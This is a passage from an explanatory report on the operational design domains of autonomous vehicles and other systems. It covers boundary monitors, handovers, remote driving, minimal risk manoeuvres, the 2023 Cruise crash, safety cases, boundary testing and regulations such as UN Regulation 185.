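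The monitor, however, can only check what its formulas can describe, which in this example is lanes and cars. A flooded right lane with no traffic satisfies the second situation as well as a dry one does, so the monitor would classify it as known. An image-based monitor might detect the water but miss an unusual arrangement of ordinary cars.

### Failures that leave the picture unchanged

Some failures in adjacent systems affect the model's input. Hodge and colleagues mention a worn sensor mounting that starts to vibrate, which could blur the images enough to trigger an OOD monitor. A failing backup battery or an overloaded assistance centre usually doesn't affect the input. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from faults that "cannot be represented in the input space".

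A monitor that uses only the input x must give the same verdict on any two situations that produce the same x. This also holds for an out-of-model-scope monitor, because it checks only what the model computes from x. During the San Francisco power failure, a dark junction looked the same on a car's camera whether four requests or 200 were waiting at the assistance centre. The car's software could recognise the dark signal correctly, so even a perfect detector of perception errors would not have raised an alarm.

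The monitor needs data from the adjacent system itself, so better image monitors cannot solve this problem. Hodge and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has to cover interactions between agents and the wider environment as well as the distribution of data. The simple quantile method would also work on figures from the adjacent system.

The invented centre described earlier receives 240 requests an hour during the blackout, or four a minute, and answers 120 an hour. Suppose that on 99% of ordinary days it never receives more than 30 requests about dark signals in any hour. In the blackout, the count passes 30 after about seven and a half minutes, when about 15 cars are waiting, compared with the 200 that would eventually be stuck. Waymo's new alert for a sudden rise in such requests seems to work similarly.

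A count of requests would still miss a single wrong answer, such as the one about the school bus in Austin.

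## What should a system do at the boundary and beyond it?

Detecting the boundary in time helps only if the system then responds well. It has five main options, and each depends on something that may be missing at the boundary.

| Response | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the ODD | A way back | A car cannot stop the rain |
| Continue with reduced capability | Knowing what still works | The car overestimates its remaining braking force |
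| Hand over to a person on board | A person who is ready in time | The driver has been reading |
| Use remote assistance or remote driving | A connection and a well-informed person | The connection drops halfway through roadworks |
| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | A suitable place to stop and a correct picture of the surroundings | The car stops on a level crossing |

### Four states and the moves between them

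Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four states, based on whether a system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its ODD. Autonomous operation is normal inside the ODD and an excursion outside it. In the other two states, the autonomy is off and a person is usually in control.

Their example is a ship that can navigate by itself wherever the channel is wide enough. If the channel's width varies, the ship may have to hand control to its crew and take it back many times. The table applies their model to the ship's most dangerous moves.

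| Move | What happens on the ship | Why it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| From normal operation to an excursion | The ship keeps steering itself into a narrow channel | The channel may be beyond its abilities |
| From normal operation to crew control inside the ODD | The ship gives up control in a wide channel | The crew may not be ready |
| From normal operation to crew control outside the ODD | The ship gives up control as the channel narrows | The crew has to take over in time |
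| From crew control to an excursion | The autonomy switches on in a narrow channel | This should never happen, and it means the system has made an error |

Hawkins and colleagues expect that switching off the autonomy is a safe way to end an excursion. But they mention the need for a successful, timely handover only when they discuss moves that start in normal operation. That need is at least as great during an excursion, because a crew that takes over in a narrow channel has less room to correct a mistake.

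Frequent switching can also cancel the benefit of autonomy. Suppose the ship travels at 10 knots, and its crew needs five minutes' notice to reach the bridge and understand the situation. The ship covers about 1.5 kilometres in that time. If a wide stretch between two narrow ones is 2 kilometres long, the crew gets only a minute and a half of rest before the next warning, so it might as well keep control throughout.

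### Returning to the domain or continuing with less

Sometimes the best response is to undo whatever took the system out of its ODD. A robotic submarine that sinks too deep can rise again, and a ship can choose a route with wider channels.

A system cannot return to its operational design domain if the weather has changed around it, and its usual fallback may not work where it has ended up. Hawkins and colleagues mention a drone that a storm blows out to sea, beyond contact with its base station. Landing is normally a sensible fallback for a drone, but not over water.

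A car can also continue under stricter limits, but the change itself takes time. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another on a motorway when rain starts. A safe gap is

d = vt + v²/2a₁ − v²/2a₂,

where v is the speed of both cars, t is the delay before the rear car brakes, a₁ is its deceleration and a₂ is that of the car in front. In this invented example, both cars travel at 100 km/h and the delay is half a second. On a dry road, with decelerations of 7 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 21 metres. On a wet road, with 4.5 and 6, it is about 35 metres.

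Suppose a car is following another at 25 metres, a safe gap on a dry road, when the road becomes wet and the safe gap grows to 35 metres. If the car drops back at 2 metres per second, it needs about five seconds to restore a safe gap, and during that time it could hit the car in front if that car braked hard. Fraunhofer's researchers set limits on how long the car may take to become safe again and on the braking capability required. The car uses these limits to decide whether it can continue or must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

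A fault in the car can also shrink its ODD. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that can brake with up to 3 kilonewtons of force, while its ODD requires only 2. If a fault reduces the available force to 2.3 kilonewtons, the ODD can stay the same. If the force falls to 1.5 kilonewtons, the car switches to a smaller ODD that requires no more than 0.98 and lowers its top speed.

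Stopping distance is proportional to v²/a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. A car that has lost half its braking force must therefore slow to √0.5, or about 71%, of its original speed to stop in the same distance. A limit of 50 km/h would become 35 km/h. Mut and colleagues instead reduce the top speed in proportion to the lost force, which would give a more cautious limit of 25 km/h.

The idea was tested in a traffic scenario in Nocturne, a driving simulator, with the impaired car limited to 5 metres per second in one run and 2 in another. The car did not collide in either run, but it failed to reach its destination in one. The impaired car was not tested without the lower speed limit, so the demonstration cannot show that the limit prevented a crash. The method also assumes that the car measures its lost braking force correctly.

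Developers have to decide early which faults a car should be able to keep driving after. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that continuing a journey after a fault may require different hardware from stopping. For example, a car that only has to pull over after losing a sensor may need less backup equipment than one that has to finish the trip.

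### Handing over to a person on board

Hawkins and colleagues warn that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after a handover. Merat, Jamson and colleagues report a matching figure from a driving-simulator experiment in *Transition to manual* (2014).

Participants sat in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome and travelled along a simulated three-lane motorway at up to 70 mph. The automation steered and kept a set distance from the car in front. On one drive, it switched off after every six minutes and came back on a minute later. On another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds or more. Merat and colleagues compared the first switch-off on each drive, measuring steering and gaze in five-second steps over the next minute.

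The drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds, then exaggerated ones for another 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds on both drives. Their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds when looking away had triggered the switch-off, but they watched the road more steadily when the switch-offs came at regular intervals.

The 35 seconds is how long steering took to settle in the experiment, and a driver may be able to brake much sooner. None of the drives was manual throughout, so the results don't show how much the same people's steering varies when they have been driving all along. The sample was also small. Forty-six people completed the study, but Merat and colleagues report results for 37 and missing data for 12, which makes 49.

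In other ways, the task in the experiment may have been too easy. All the participants had used the simulator and its automation before, and none of the handovers that Merat and colleagues analysed coincided with an emergency. A driver who takes over in fog or at a crash scene has to understand the danger as well as steer.

Even so, the figure has large consequences for a safety margin. A car at 70 mph travels about 1.1 kilometres in 35 seconds. In the earlier fog example, allowing 35 seconds for a handover instead of 10 for pulling over would raise the visibility threshold from 240 metres to

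150 + 20 + 5 × (4 + 35) = 365 metres.

J3016 requires a Level 3 feature to give several seconds' notice, which may be enough time for someone to grab the wheel but probably not for their steering to become steady.

A later study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, examined planned, non-urgent handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Its 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Handovers took significantly longer when they had been reading, and the times were substantially longer than those in earlier publications. The study also criticises designing handovers around the average driver. If a car allows only the median time, half of drivers will need longer.

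A driver can also respond quickly to a handover while having poor awareness of the situation. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* cites an experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers reacted to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than when they had been driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situational awareness. A car that registers a successful handover as soon as it detects hands on the wheel would not detect this problem. The thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* adds that the sudden change of task causes a spike in workload.

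Handovers at a boundary combine these problems. The car gives up control when fog thickens or lanes close, so the person has to drive the hardest part of the journey after easy hours that gave them little reason to watch the road. In earlier simulator studies by Merat's laboratory, people turned to distractions such as DVDs more as the level of automation rose. They paid more attention in heavy traffic, but still drove worse when an incident meant they had to take control and change lanes.

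People also lose practice. Someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car that drives itself for 295 of them would get five hours of practice, mostly in difficult conditions. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could keep up their skills through formal certification, as commercial pilots do.

They also describe problems with deciding who should be in control. A person who does not understand why the car is slowing down may override it and make the situation worse. If the transfer of control is unclear, the person and the system may each act as though the other is steering. Handover is therefore better suited to a motorway exit that the car can announce minutes ahead than to water it detects 50 metres away.

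### When is remote driving permissible?

Remote advice can come too late, as it did for the stalled cars in San Francisco, or be wrong, as it was about a school bus in Austin. A remotely driven car also depends on its connection from moment to moment.

A driverless car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD might call a remote driver, who steers it through and then returns control. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) ask in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* what happens if the connection drops halfway. The car's automated system then has to stop the car safely in conditions that the system was not designed for. This backup would work inside the ODD, where the car has little need of a remote driver.

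The example shows a weakness in the four-state model, which treats operation outside the ODD as safe when a person is in control. That is reasonable for a ship with its crew on the bridge, but a remote driver can lose control at any moment.

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving and remote assistance only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. This rule creates a second ODD for remote operation, which may be larger than the automated system's ODD, because a system built only to stop safely may work in conditions where the car cannot complete a whole journey by itself.

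In their example, a car may use a motorway at up to 80 km/h. Its automated system drives in dry weather. In rain, a remote driver takes over, and a dedicated system on board can still bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the connection fails. Neither system can handle snow, so the authorities might approve the service for summer but not for winter.

The usual alternative is to restrict remote driving to areas with good network coverage. Brettin and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, because the manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or how many others use the network. Simply braking in a straight line is not an adequate fallback either, since several of the same researchers concluded in an earlier simulation study that it could be unsafe on an urban road with a human-driven car behind.

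A level crossing shows how the rule works. Suppose a remote driver takes a 5-metre car over the tracks at 20 km/h, and the car must not stop on a 10-metre stretch of road. It has to travel 15 metres to get clear, which takes 2.7 seconds. If the connection fails before the car reaches that stretch, the car can stop. If the connection fails while the car is on the tracks, stopping there could be fatal, so the car has to keep going by itself.

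A reliable connection reduces this risk without removing it. If the connection fails once in every 10 hours of driving, the chance of a failure during one crossing is

2.7 / 36,000 = 0.000075,

or about one in 13,300. A fleet that makes 4,000 crossings a day would lose a connection on the tracks about once every three days. Under the rule, the crossing belongs to the remote-driving ODD only if the car can check the road ahead and clear the tracks without help. The remote driver must also wait until there is room for the car on the far side, because otherwise it would have no safe manoeuvre if the connection failed.

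Stopping safely in a tunnel requires a longer manoeuvre. If there is no hard shoulder and the lay-bys are 500 metres apart, a car travelling at 60 km/h may need 30 seconds to reach one. If it stopped in its lane, another vehicle might hit it, and it could block the emergency services. It has to stay in its lane, keep its distance and find the lay-by without a remote driver and possibly without satellite positioning. A car that can do this for 30 seconds can probably drive through most of the tunnel.

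The rule lets remote driving extend the ODD most where a short, simple manoeuvre is safe, such as a slow passage through roadworks with a wide verge. A remote driver adds little where stopping is as difficult as driving. Brettin and colleagues concede that their dedicated stopping system would itself be a Level 4 system, and building one is hard. They suggest possible exceptions for rescues, natural disasters and war zones, where leaving the car behind could be more dangerous than driving it without a fallback.

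The proposal is conceptual and has not yet passed peer review, and one of its four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company. It also conflicts with an ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, under which the automated driving system performs the manoeuvre itself, without a dedicated system. Under the ISO approach, the main system's mistakes can carry over into the manoeuvre, as a 2023 crash in San Francisco illustrates.

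### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove across the junction. A pedestrian was crossing the road on the far side, against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

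Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and later filed a redacted copy of the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The table shows the sequence of events that Exponent reconstructed from the car's data.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
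| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 3.8 | The traction control activates because she is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

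Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But an attentive human would have realised that the car had hit something and not driven on without checking.

The car drove on because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over and stop in the outermost lane after a side collision. The software distinguished the two using its record of where objects had been just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and made the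 car pull over.

Even that choice should not have moved the car far, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware fault that could have contributed to the dragging. Intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not cause it either, because the software treated a collision with any object other than a vehicle as a collision with a pedestrian. The decisive error in San Francisco was about position, whereas in Tempe changing classifications had prevented Uber's software from predicting a woman's path.

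The car had other evidence that something was wrong. Its left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them. The check on the wheels eventually stopped the car, but the software never recognized that a person was underneath. According to notes of Cruise's internal review, a remote assistant could "see and hear bumps" as the car moved, but the law firm that Cruise hired could not interview the assistant to confirm this. The second movement lasted only about seven seconds, so anyone working remotely had very little time to intervene.

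California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The law firm's review, which Koopman (2024) distinguishes from Exponent's technical analysis, concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm worked for both Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) notes, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise.

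### What a minimal risk manoeuvre has to take into account

Cruise's software chose a manoeuvre that ordinarily reduces risk by moving the car out of the way of traffic. The manoeuvre depended on correctly identifying what the car had hit, where the person was, and whether the car had already reached a suitable place to stop. The software got the last two wrong. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it stops the car. They also note that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, because the lowest available risk may still be unacceptable.

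A separate stopping system like the one proposed might have avoided Cruise's error if it had used different sensors. With only the same lidar data, it would probably have made the same mistake about where the woman was.

A developer could also require the car to stay put after hitting anything other than a vehicle, unless it can confirm that nobody is underneath or in front. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 such contacts, nearly all with bags, cones and branches, but two trap a person where the software cannot detect them. Staying put every time avoids dragging those two people, which could happen if the cars pulled over, but it also blocks a lane up to 998 times for no benefit, and some of those blockages may delay an ambulance. A sensor that could check the space beneath the car would make most of those stops unnecessary.

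## What must a developer show about behaviour at the boundary?

Cruise had a sensible rule that a car should stay put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but the software did not apply it when it was needed. A developer therefore has to show both that the software contains a response and that the response will work when it is needed. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

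### Three claims about leaving the domain

Hawkins and colleagues split a safety case into two arguments, one about operation inside the ODD and one about operation outside it. The second rests on three claims, which the table applies to the motorway car that the police divert onto a minor road.

| Claim | Evidence | What the developer shows for the diverted car |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises when it is leaving its ODD | A description of how it interprets the boundary, reasons why its sensors can support that interpretation, and an assessment of dangerous recognition errors and their remedies | The car can tell the minor road from the motorway even if its map is out of date |
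| It stays sufficiently safe outside | An analysis of hazards outside the ODD, a strategy for minimising the risk, reasons for choosing that strategy, and test results showing that the system carries it out | The car can stop safely on a road with oncoming traffic and no hard shoulder |
| It stays safe while crossing the boundary | A model of the possible moves between states, and an assessment of the unsafe ones | The car keeps control until the driver has taken over, and the automation cannot switch back on while the car is on the minor road |

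To support the second claim, developers have to describe conditions they did not design the system for. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this description cannot be complete, because people can analyse only what they can imagine. They suggest using a table to compare the main features inside and outside the ODD, then looking for hazards with a method such as STPA. STPA also revealed the dependencies in the San Francisco outage.

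Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who build the car usually decide this, although passengers and other road users bear the risk. They want developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision.

### How one wrong reading defeats the argument

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through a similar argument for self-driving lorries that travel between logistics hubs. The lorry's ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snow. The main claim is that the lorry does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. To support this, the developer must show that the software classifies each condition correctly, that it recognises an exit by comparing those conditions with the ODD's limits, and that a recognised exit triggers a minimal risk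 manoeuvre.

Suppose heavy snow falls and the software classifies it as light.

| Step | Heavy snow, classified correctly | Heavy snow, classified as light |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the ODD | Outside | Inside |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Starts | Does not start |
| Result | The lorry stops | The lorry keeps driving in snow it was not designed for |

In the right-hand column, the comparison and the manoeuvre both work as designed, because light snow is inside the ODD and the lorry should stop only if the software reports an exit. Separate tests of the two parts could therefore all pass even though the main claim is false.

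In an invented example, the software recognises 95% of heavy snowfalls, reports an exit in 99.9% of the cases it recognises, and completes the manoeuvre in 99% of the cases it reports. The chance that all three steps succeed is

0.95 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 94.0%.

Raising the manoeuvre's success rate to 99.9% would increase this to only 94.8%, while raising the recognition rate to 99% would increase it to 97.9%. A company might still spend more effort on the manoeuvre, because it can practise stopping on any dry day but has to wait for heavy snow to test recognition. Loba and colleagues warn that developers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have. They want developers to write the argument alongside the system from the start, so that they can still change the design if they find a gap in the evidence.

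After deployment, the developer would monitor each claim with a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether the claim still holds. One possible indicator is the share of heavy snowfalls that the software fails to detect. If that share exceeds the threshold, the developer might change the sensors or narrow the ODD.

The lorry's own log cannot provide this figure, since it would record each missed snowfall as light snow. The company needs an independent record, such as data from roadside weather stations. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of heavy snowfalls, the company would need records of 299 separate heavy snowfalls, none of which the software missed.

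A template for the argument can also have gaps. In the lorry example, Loba and colleagues add the claim about triggering the manoeuvre because their starting template lacks it. Without that claim, a developer's argument could look complete even if the vehicle recognises a danger and keeps driving, as Waymo's car did at the flooded road in San Antonio.

### Choosing tests near a limit

Software often fails near a limit, so testers choose values just inside and just outside it. The earlier invented specification allowed a car to drive on urban roads at up to 50 km/h, in up to 2 millimetres of rain an hour, and at no more than 30 km/h when it was both dark and raining. The first tests might be these:

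| Limit | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.9 mm/h | 2.1 mm/h |
| Speed | 49 km/h | 51 km/h |
| Speed when dark and raining | 29 km/h | 31 km/h |
| Road type | Last urban street before the motorway | Motorway slip road |

The car controls its own speed, so it should never reach 31 km/h on a dark, wet street. Testers can instead let it drive at 42 km/h in the rain at dusk and check that it slows down as the light fades. This tests the limit as conditions change, which is how a car would usually reach it.

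A monitor with a safety margin has two limits to test. In the earlier fog example, the ODD required visibility of at least 150 metres, but the monitor reacted at 240. Testers would check that the monitor reports an exit when its reading falls below 240 metres, and that the car has stopped by the time visibility reaches 150. Testing only at 150 metres would show whether the car had stopped, but not how much of the margin it had used.

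They also need to repeat the tests with adjacent systems missing. The number of combinations then grows quickly:

| What the tests vary | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rain: well inside, just inside or just outside the limit | 3 | 3 |
| Speed: the same three positions | 3 | 9 |
| Light: day or night | 2 | 18 |
| Road: urban or motorway | 2 | 36 |
| Mobile link: working, slow or lost | 3 | 108 |
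| Positioning: working, inaccurate or lost | 3 | 324 |
| Remote assistance: available, slow or unavailable | 3 | 972 |
| Main power: working, weak or lost | 3 | 2,916 |

At ten minutes each, these tests would take 486 hours. Running each test in all four situations that Hawkins and colleagues list, such as approaching the boundary from inside and re-entering from outside, would take 1,944 hours.

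Testers can save time by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Each test covers many pairs, so about a dozen tests are enough for this table. But light, rain and speed alone have 18 combinations, so a dozen tests must leave out at least six. One of the omitted combinations could be the one of darkness, rain and speed that the specification forbids.

Pairwise testing also treats failures as unrelated, but one power cut can disable signals, slow the mobile network and delay remote assistance. Testers should therefore add combinations of failures that share a cause, even if those failures would be very unlikely to coincide by chance.

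Simulation makes it practical to test thousands of cases, but the developer has to show that the simulated rain or radio link behaves like the real one. Another option is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model always has a stated property. For example, a developer could prove that the program correctly compares any four readings with the specification. The proof would cover every value, including those between the test points, but it could not show that the rain sensor gives the right reading. Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining formal verification with tests.

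### What boundary coverage measures

*ODD boundary coverage* (Learnout, 2026) proposes measuring whether a set of tests exercises the limits of an ODD, since even a large number of tests may all fall well inside them. In a simple version of such a measure, tests that cross 15 of 20 listed limits have 75% coverage. The measure can reveal, for example, that a company with a million simulated kilometres has never tested a positioning failure.

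The coverage figure shows how much was tested but does not show whether the car passed. It also depends on which conditions are listed, so if nobody has listed standing water, the tests can reach 100% without including a flood. One crossing of a boundary may count as much as a hundred, even if the car recognises heavy rain at 28 km/h but not at 48 km/h.

Learnout runs the company Deontic, whose tool can also infer an ODD from existing tests. This could help a team with poor documentation. However, an inferred ODD may leave out conditions that nobody tested, so high coverage of it is weaker evidence than high coverage of an ODD that engineers wrote independently.

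### What the standards ask

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, under this standard, developers set criteria for acceptable risk and turn them into measurable targets for simulation, track tests and road tests. Their example of a hazard at the boundary is a hands-off driving feature that misclassifies a road as inside its operational design domain and lets drivers release the wheel where they still need to steer.

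UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It includes safety performance indicators, and Loba and colleagues apply these to the boundary by counting undetected snowfalls and failed minimal risk manoeuvres.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for a structured safety argument that developers maintain throughout a system's life. Loba and colleagues note its warning that certain operating conditions can undermine the argument for an AI component. A developer would therefore have to reconsider evidence from clear weather before relying on it in snow.

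A developer who analyses a feature only under ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics and software, can miss a hazard at the boundary. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed unintended activation of hands-off driving under that standard and found that it needed no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. When they analysed it under ISO 21448, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and called for a further assessment of the remaining risk.

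### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations has written the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, Regulation 185, but it is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period for objections on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 in the countries that have not opted out, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

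The regulation relies more on the developer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after approval than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The representative of the car makers' international association said the industry was satisfied with the result. This approach suits boundaries that differ between systems, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

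Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions that require developers to explain how their tests give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which methods, measures and targets they used to decide what is reasonable. Developers must also select scenarios in which the system has to start its fallback. These provisions effectively require evidence that the system detects when it leaves the ODD and responds safely. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in emphasising this part of the regulation.

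Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the developer's claims. Under a proposal for official guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

According to UN News (2026), developers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Under recommendations also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the recorders would log ODD exits and fallback responses. But a lorry that misclassified heavy snow as light snow would log neither, so investigators would need its raw sensor data or an outside weather record to find out that it had left its ODD.

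What a developer must show about regional emergencies is less clear. A developer must cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and after the San Francisco outage it would be hard to call a blackout unforeseeable. However, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the drafting group left remote assistance and connectivity, among other topics, out of the first version and listed them for later. Both were central to the question of why cars stopped during the outage.

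### The European Union's rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Since 2022, companies have been able to register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under a special scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

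The parking system must check its activation conditions against its ODD and move directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage. The rules let the car continue its trip if an inaccurate position briefly places it outside the car park and the system then confirms that it is still inside. This avoids unnecessary stops, but the clause sets no time limit for the confirmation.

Two clauses deal directly with adjacent systems. The first requires any outside information the car relies on, such as data from sensors in the car park, to be available, compatible and secure throughout the car's operation. The second makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the parking requirements, even if another company runs part of the service, such as maintaining those sensors.

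The operating manual must include strategies for unexpected incidents and a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The parking rules do not specifically mention a regional emergency. The clause that lets the approval authority demand extra test scenarios covers only scenarios that are part of the ODD, so it gives the authority less scope to test behaviour beyond the boundary than the proposed guidance on the United Nations regulation would.

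### Great Britain and California

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard and leaves most technical detail to later regulations, which will largely determine what a developer must prove about an ODD exit or a citywide blackout. Under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For cars with a person ready to take over, the Act provides for a "transition demand", which gives that person time to take control. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents.

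When California opened its roads to driverless cars in 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies applying to deploy them to certify that the cars could not drive themselves in areas outside their stated ODD. The companies also had to describe how the cars would react if they left it. Companies testing cars had to report collisions.

AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, deals with regional emergencies more directly. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out. The law also provides for a dedicated telephone line for emergency services.

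These powers did not yet apply during the San Francisco outage, and they might have helped only partly. An early message could have kept more cars from entering the blackout area. But even if a company sends an instruction within two minutes, it may be unable to move a car that is waiting for a remote assistant or stuck behind another robotaxi. A regulator would therefore need to test how long a fleet takes to clear an area when communications are poor.

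### Should developers have to prove that they are ready for an earthquake?

After the outage, Philip Koopman argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", Insurance Journal reported. He reasoned that a company's poor response to a blackout gives regulators reason to doubt how it would handle something worse. An earthquake could cut power and mobile service at the same time, damage roads and bring out far more emergency vehicles that need clear streets.

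Koopman and Missy Cummings also want companies to meet further permit conditions once their fleets grow beyond a certain size. The invented assistance centre from the earlier example shows why size matters. It can answer 120 requests an hour, and during a blackout each moving car makes 0.6 requests an hour. The largest fleet it can serve without a growing backlog is

120 / 0.6 = 200 cars.

If an earthquake doubled the requests from each car and kept half the staff from working, the limit would fall to

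60 / 1.2 = 50 cars.

A company could pass every test with 40 cars and then fail with 400 running the same software. Regulators who assess only the individual car before granting a permit would not see this problem.

In its statement on the outage, which was not a reply to Koopman, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation checks to match its current scale.

Waymo now gives its cars information about blackouts. This answers part of Koopman's concern, because fewer requests for help would leave more capacity for the cars that need it. But an earthquake could break the connection that carries this information. A car that crosses junctions more decisively may also be less cautious where the road is cracked or a building has collapsed.

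No company can stage an earthquake, and a simulation would depend on guesses about which roads and phone masts survive, but regulators could ask for proof of narrower claims. They could disconnect a group of test cars all at once and check whether each one moves out of the road, or send an assistance centre ten times its usual number of requests with half its staff absent. A company that passed both tests might still be unprepared for rubble in the road, but it would have shown that its cars can get out of an ambulance's way without waiting for an answer from the assistance centre.

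## Does the method work outside road vehicles?

The methods described so far suit a machine that can measure most of its surroundings and stop. A landing aircraft cannot stop in the air, a program that reads medical scans has only the image and the patient's record, and a general-purpose AI model may receive any text. How much of the method carries over to a new field depends on whether anyone can measure the boundary, whether the system can detect it in time, and whether it has a safe fallback.

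| Field | Measuring the boundary | Noticing it in operation | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Possible for height and position, harder for image content | Aircraft already carry most of the instruments | Break off the landing, or hand over to a pilot |
| Medicine | Easy for a patient's age, harder for the effects of a new scanner | Depends on correct hospital records | A clinician reads the scan |
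| Farming | Possible for slope, rain and stubble height | Fails if the machine cannot recognise what its domain excludes | Stop in the field |
| General-purpose AI | Possible for tools and permissions, hard for the purpose of a request | Often impossible from the text alone | Depends on the task in progress |

### Aviation: separate domains for the system and the network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the domain of a whole system from that of its machine-learning component, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. It uses "ODD" for the constituent's domain and "operational domain" for the system's. In road driving, "operational domain" usually means whatever conditions a vehicle actually meets, but in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) refers to a system's "declared" or "intended" operational domain, so the developer has to set its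 limits in advance.

A hypothetical landing system shows why the two domains need separate limits. The system's operational domain extends to 3 nautical miles from a runway 45 metres wide. Its camera produces images 4,000 pixels wide that cover 60 degrees, so at that distance the runway is about 31 pixels across. To save computing time, the software shrinks each image to 640 pixels wide before passing it to the network, which reduces the runway to about 5 pixels.

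If the network needs at least 10 pixels, its ODD ends about 1.5 nautical miles from the runway. An aircraft at 140 knots takes 39 seconds to get from the system's limit to the network's and needs another means of guidance during that time. A sharper camera image could extend the network's ODD without changing the system's operational domain.

In aeronautical products, the limits of a machine learning component concern the data it receives. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this approach with that of the car industry, which develops ODDs from driving scenarios.

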